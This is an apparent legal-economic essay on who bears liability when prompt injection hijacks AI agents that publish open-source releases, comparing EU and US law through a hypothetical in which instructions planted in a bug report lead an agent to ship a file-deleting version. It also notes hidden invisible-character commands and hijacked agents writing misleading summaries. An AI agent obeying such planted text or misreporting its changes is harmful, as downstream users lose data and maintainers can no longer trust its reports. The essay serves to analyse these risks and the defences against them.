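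Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that by the end of September OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI was still an open legal question. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that calling such agents "rogue" helps the company's defence by drawing attention away from its managers' decisions. The word "hijacked" can similarly draw attention away from whoever gave the agent access to the keys.

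Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, proposes treating advanced AI the way US courts treat activities like blasting with explosives. People who carry out such activities must pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were, so victims don't have to prove negligence. This rule makes sense for a company testing a model that can break into other companies' systems, but less for a volunteer whose agent sorts bug reports, because the volunteer can remove most of the danger by keeping the keys away from the agent.

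### An example with destroyed patient data

Suppose a volunteer maintains a free library for storing documents and lets an agent publish new releases. In March 2027 an attacker plants instructions in a bug report, and the agent follows them and publishes a version that deletes files. A company that sells record-keeping software to doctors includes that version in an update. The company began selling the software in January 2027, so the new EU rules apply.

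Twenty clinics lose their patient records and spend $50,000 each restoring them, for a total of $1 million. One patient receives a drug that the lost record would have warned against and suffers harm worth $400,000.

In the EU, the software company owes the injured patient the full $400,000, even if it was careful and the doctor should have asked about allergies. It can try to recover part of this from others who were at fault, but it has no claim against the volunteer under the Directive.

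The clinics can't claim under the Directive, because they are businesses and used the data for work. The other patients can't claim for their lost records either, because the exclusion applies even to data used only partly for work. Those patients might have a claim under data protection law, which the Directive leaves intact. If the release had instead deleted a health diary that a patient kept on a phone for private use, the maker of the diary app would have to pay to restore it, unless the patient had a free backup.

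The clinics would have to rely on their contracts with the software company. If each contract caps claims at one year's fees, or $10,000, they recover $200,000 in total and bear the other $800,000. They could also sue the volunteer for negligence under national law, but the volunteer probably couldn't pay.

In the United States, the injured patient could sue the software company, the clinic and the volunteer for negligence, but would have to prove carelessness. A claim against the software company without proof of fault would depend on whether the court treats software as a product, which US courts have not settled. The clinics would have the same contracts with the same limits, and their claims outside those contracts would depend on whether the court treats deleted records as property damage or as a purely financial loss. Courts disagree about that too.

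| Loss | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's injury, $400,000 | Software company pays without proof of fault | Patient usually has to prove negligence |
| Clinics' costs, $1 million | $200,000 through contracts | $200,000 through contracts, possibly more if data count as property |
| Other patients' lost records | Possible data protection claim | Probably little without further harm |

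Another EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the clinics. It would have made it easier for victims, including businesses, to prove that someone's negligent use of AI had harmed them. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 the European Parliament argued about reviving it, with Socialists and Greens in favour and the centre-right opposed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Neither idea would help much if the only negligent party were a volunteer without money.

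### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have prevented the accident most cheaply. When an attacker hijacks a maintenance agent, who that is depends on which precaution would have prevented the hijacking.

Suppose 10,000 projects use the same agent, and each maintainer needs two hours to learn how to restrict it safely. That takes 20,000 hours, or about $1.9 million at FreeBSD's rate. If the vendor instead spends 500 hours making the safe settings the default, that costs about $46,000. The vendor should therefore be liable for unsafe defaults. But if a maintainer deliberately switches off the safe settings, the maintainer could have prevented the harm most cheaply by leaving them on.

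A platform can protect projects whichever agent they use, for example by refusing releases that no person has approved. The maker of the final product can wait before installing new versions. A company that waited one day would have avoided the altered version of Cline, which was available for only eight hours. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and a one-day wait wouldn't have helped against the XZ backdoor, which went unnoticed for weeks.

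EU law makes the final manufacturer liable to the victims, although the vendor or the maintainer can usually prevent a hijacking more cheaply. There is still a good case for this rule, because victims can find the manufacturer, and it chose the library and can usually pay. The rule also gives the manufacturer a reason to help the volunteer maintainer release the library safely.

### When the defendant has no money

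Liability can make people more careful only if they have something to lose. Suppose that requiring a person to approve every release lowers the yearly chance of the hijacking in the example from 0.5% to 0.05%. The value of approval to a party that could lose the amount *A* is

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *A*

where *p*₀ is the chance of a hijacking without approval and *p*₁ is the chance with it. The total harm in the example is $1.4 million, so approval is worth $6,300 a year to everyone together. If the project publishes 50 releases a year and each takes half an hour to check, approval costs about $2,300. It is clearly worth doing.

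But if the volunteer has only $20,000 in savings, approval reduces their expected loss by only $90. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof, because a court can't make them pay more than they have. Most volunteers also care about their users and reputation, so they may check releases anyway. But raising the damages they owe from $1.4 million to $10 million wouldn't make them any more careful.

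The problem is worse when there is no defendant. Lopez (2026) argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that suing works when a company owns the agent, but that nobody is accountable for an agent without an owner.

The software company has more at stake than the volunteer. It would owe $600,000 in the EU version of the example, so approval is worth $2,700 a year to it. It could pay the volunteer $2,300 to check every release and still benefit. If several companies use the library, some could still free-ride, but liability gives all of them a reason to pay a maintainer for this work.

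### Vendor liability, insurance and human approval

If vendors had to pay for all the harm from hijacked agents, they would have a strong reason to make their products safer. In the example, the expected harm is $7,000 a year without human approval and $700 with it. A vendor that charges $2,400 a year couldn't afford to pay $7,000, so it would probably restrict what its agents can publish or raise its prices. The average cost should be much lower, though, because hijacking a typical project would do far less damage. Vendors might also stop giving maintainers free access, and some volunteers would switch to models they can run on their own computers, which may leave victims with no vendor to sue. Full vendor liability would also give maintainers less reason to be careful, so it seems better to hold vendors liable only for unsafe defaults and for defects in their own tools.

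Insurance is a more direct way to compensate victims when a defendant can't pay. But a volunteer who earns nothing from a project is unlikely to buy a policy, and requiring one by law would probably lead many to stop using agents or stop maintaining the project. A foundation could insure its projects as a group, and product makers could insure the libraries they ship. Their insurers could charge lower premiums if a person approves each release. The main difficulty is that one bad release can harm thousands of policyholders on the same day, so insurers can't spread the risk as they do with house fires. The Directive requires the Commission to report by December 2030 on whether product liability insurance is available. It also lets countries set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims who can't recover anything from a liable party.

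Human approval has the smallest effect on how volunteers use agents. The agent can still sort reports and draft fixes, and the maintainer only has to approve what the project publishes. In the example, that takes 25 hours a year, which is a burden for a volunteer but a small part of the work of maintaining a busy library.

Approval works only if an attacker can't bypass it. Cline already required a maintainer to approve its main releases, but anyone with the keys for its automatic test releases could publish to the same users. The package registry therefore needs to enforce the rule itself and let agents submit only drafts. Whoever approves a release also has to examine the changes themselves, since a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary. Even the text the agent read may look harmless. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes cases in which invisible characters could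 hide commands from the user.

A tired maintainer may still approve a bad release without reading it properly. A registry could require a second reviewer for the most widely used packages, but 311 packages near the top of PyPI appear to have only one maintainer, and somebody would have to pay the second reviewer for each. If the law made volunteers personally liable for missing something, some would refuse to approve releases, and users would wait longer for security fixes.
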